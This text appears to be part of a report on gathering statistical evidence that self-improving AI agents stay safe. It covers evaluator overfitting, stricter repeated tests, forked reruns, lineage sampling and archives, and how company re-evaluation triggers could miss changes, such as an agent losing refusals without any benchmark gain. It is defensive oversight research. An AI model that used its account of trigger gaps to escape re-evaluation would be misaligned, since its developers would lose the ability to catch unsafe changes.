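A held-out set becomes unreliable sooner when developers get detailed feedback from it. For example, a set might contain 100 records of agent behaviour, half of them harmful, and 101 evaluators might label each record by tossing a coin. If a developer looks up each evaluator's score on the set, reverses the labels of any that scored below half, and combines all 101 by majority vote, the combined evaluator will label about 79% of the set correctly. It will label only 50% of new records correctly, because the original labels are random and the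 improvement came entirely from using the 101 scores.

A developer can instead limit the feedback from the test. If the test returns only "pass" or "fail" and the developer stops at the first pass, the failed attempts reveal very little. Requiring about 600 clean trials per candidate, twice the usual 300, then keeps the chance of passing any agent with a 1% failure rate below 5% over 20 attempts. This limit no longer holds if the developer reads the failed cases and trains on them.

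One option for a search that never stops is to test each release on new cases and make the test gradually stricter, so that the total chance of a wrong pass stays at or below 5% however many releases follow. With a standard schedule, the first release needs about 350 clean trials and the thousandth about 1,720. Those numbers are manageable, but the stricter tests reject more good agents. An agent that fails only once in 1,000 tasks passes the first test about 70% of the time and the thousandth about 18% of the time. This is the conflict between safety and improvement that Scrivens describes, expressed in terms of ordinary testing.

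### Running the search again from the same point

A claim about the process that produces the agents needs evidence from several runs, because one chance event early in a run may have shaped the behavior of all thousand agents tested from it.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggested running a search for a fixed time, then forking it into independent copies with different random seeds, so that each copy makes different random choices. The more the copies diverge, the more the outcome depends on chance after the fork. The idea comes from biology, where Stephen Jay Gould argued that evolution, if replayed, would probably not produce human-level intelligence again. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggested varying the selection pressures and settings to find out which reliably steer the outcome.

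They wanted to know whether anyone can predict what a search will produce, but their design also supports a safety claim. If a developer forks a search into 59 copies, runs each for another month, and finds no agent above the harm limit in any of them, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such continuations would produce one. With ten copies, the same result would only show, at the same confidence, that the figure is below 26%. With five, the number of runs that Simione and Nolfi made per method, it would only show that the figure is below 45%.

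If nearly all the copies fail, the cause is probably their settings or shared history. If only one of 59 fails, chance seems a more likely cause, and forking again from earlier and later points would help find when the failure became likely. The result applies only to runs that start from the same point, with the same settings and for the same length of time. If the developer releases an agent from the best-looking copy, that agent needs a new test, for the same reason as in the example of the 50 candidates.

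This takes a lot of computing. A POET run takes about ten days, so 59 copies forked at the halfway point would take about 295 days on the same hardware, though they could run in parallel on more machines. The copies also can't reproduce a search that learns from real users, because nobody can replay the users' behavior.

When Ecoffet and colleagues wrote, existing studies of chance in evolving programs did not cover safety or control. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, later came close with 48 searches, three of which still ended with an unsafe program after rescoring. If we treat the searches as independent samples of one process, the true share could be as high as about 15%, compared with the observed 6%. These searches evolved small programs, which takes far less compute than repeating whole training runs of language models.

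### Lineages and archives

A developer who can do only one run can still learn more from it than the score of its best agent. One way is to sample whole lineages, testing each sampled agent and all the ancestors it came from. This can show which change introduced a fault and whether the fault spread to all the descendants. It also keeps the developer from counting 300 agents that inherited the same flaw from one ancestor as 300 separate observations, when they are closer to one.

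The sample has to include lineages that died out. An agent that the search discarded after one generation may have done damage while it ran, so sampling only survivors would make the process look safer than it was. Testing 30 lineages of 20 agents, with 300 trials per agent, takes 180,000 trials. Even then, the results describe only that run, because its lineages share a starting point and an evaluator.

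The other way is to archive old agents and test them again later. When people discover a new kind of harm, they can check whether earlier agents already caused it. Retesting an old agent on its old test also shows whether the evaluator has drifted. The model weights are cheap to store. A 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so 500 saved versions take about 7 terabytes. It is harder to save everything else that affected the agent's behaviour, including its memory, its tools and the version of the software it ran in.

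Developers have used archives for safety more than they have used forks. Shao and colleagues ran refusal tests every ten steps, and *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* reports a longer series. Both depend on testing an agent at many points in one run. Such evidence remains scarce for self-improving systems in general. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) lists independent validation among the field's central constraints.

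### What companies and laws require after a change

The leading developers all have written rules on when a changed model needs to be re-evaluated. These rules cover only severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and most use the model's capabilities as a starting point.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another if it has meaningful new capabilities or clearly better performance, and Google believes this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To check, Google compares saved versions of the model when a post-training run (further training after the main run) ends. It considers factors such as the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores, and may add light versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

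Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, relies more on scheduled reports. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskiest internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research. The reports must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This would probably include a model that runs a search to improve itself.

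OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers changes in how a model is used as well as changes in the model itself. Allowing customers to fine-tune a model, or publishing its weights, can require a new evaluation if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. An update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability can also require one. But according to a footnote, fine-tuned versions of a model below the "High" capability threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly. A model that has trained itself further resembles a fine-tuned one, so it could fall under this exemption.

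OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company means to follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet the EU AI Act. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined", it carries out a new risk assessment and updates its report on the model as appropriate. The framework's examples of what could undermine that basis include further post-training, riskier uses and serious incidents. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is needed. It can skip the update if capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

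The same document serves as OpenAI's framework under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. For that law, OpenAI lists publishing reports on covered models and reviewing the framework at least every 12 months. It presents updating a model's report after a change as a duty under the EU rules only.

In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to writing down the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk would no longer hold. This may be the most useful part of the framework. If a developer names a trigger in advance, such as a change in the agent's memory or in the tasks it receives, it does not need to argue afterwards about whether the change was material.

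### Would the triggers fire?

An agent can change through its own search without setting off any of the usual triggers for re-evaluation. The compute trigger is the easiest to avoid. Legal compute thresholds determine which models the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers, but the Red Queen Gödel Machine never trains its model, so it adds nothing to the model's compute total.

Time-based triggers do prompt re-evaluation, but late when a system changes quickly. POET's ten-day runs each made more than nine thousand replacements, and at that pace a search would make over 160,000 between two half-yearly checks. SE-Agent lost nearly half of its refusals in three rounds.

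The companies rely most on capability gains to trigger a new safety evaluation, but an agent can stop refusing harmful requests without any gain on a general benchmark. A check at the end of a post-training run can also miss changes, because an open-ended search has no natural end and an agent that changes only its memory never has a post-training run. The table applies each kind of trigger to three changes from earlier experiments, as if they had happened to a model large enough for the rules to cover.

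| Change | Compute trigger | Time trigger | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model trains on tasks it sets itself, as in Absolute Zero | Only if the run is large | At the next scheduled check | Probably, since the average benchmark score rose by ten points |
| Saved strategies enter the agent's prompt, as in SE-Agent | No | At the next scheduled check | Only if the test includes the strategies and they raise the score |
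| The permission rules change around a program that stays the same | No | At the next scheduled check | No |

OpenAI's broader wording about a "materially undermined" basis could cover all three rows, but someone has to notice the change first. Anthropic's 30 days likewise start when the company makes its determination, not when the model changes.

Events in 2026 suggest that companies often discover that a safety result no longer applies by using the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in new ways that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI found the failures through this use, not through a scheduled retest or a capability score, then paused access and built new evaluations from them.

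OpenAI has since moved towards checks during training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also said that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

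*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that research jobs in which models act as agents must have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe. OpenAI's Control Room system can cut off such a job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. This comes closer to what an evolutionary search needs, but if a developer runs the whole search as one job, a safety case written at the start may describe agents that the search replaced long ago.

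When a search is changing an agent, safety checks would work better if scheduled by the number of accepted changes than by the number of months. Suppose the search accepts one change an hour and a harmful one arrives at a random time. With a check every six months, about 2,200 more changes will follow, on average, before the next check. With a check every 100 changes, about 50 will. Checking every 100 changes, with 300 trials per check, would take roughly 13,000 trials in half a year, and each check would have a 95% chance of catching a fault that causes harm in 1% of tasks. Changes from outside the search, such as new tools, users or rules, would need their own triggers for a check.

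### Matching claims to evidence

In the table, "clean" means that no test found harm above the limit, and every figure is for 95% confidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | When it needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| This agent fails in under 1% of tasks like these. | 300 clean, independent trials by a reliable evaluator | When the agent, its tools or the mix of tasks changes |
| The best of these candidates is as safe as it looks. | A test of the winner on cases that played no part in choosing it | When the developer uses those cases to choose again |
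| The new version is nearly as safe as the old one. | The old result, and a comparison of what both versions do on the same tasks | When the allowances for successive changes exceed the limit |
| No unsafe agent has passed in any release so far. | New cases for each release, and a test that gets stricter each time | At every release |
| Fewer than 5% of runs from this point will produce an unsafe agent within a month. | 59 clean forked runs with different seeds | When the settings, the evaluator or the length of the run changes |
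| Few lineages in this run became unsafe. | A random sample of lineages, including those that died out | When the run continues |
| Today's agents are no less safe than last year's. | Archived agents and current ones, on the same tests with the same evaluator | When the agents or the tests change |
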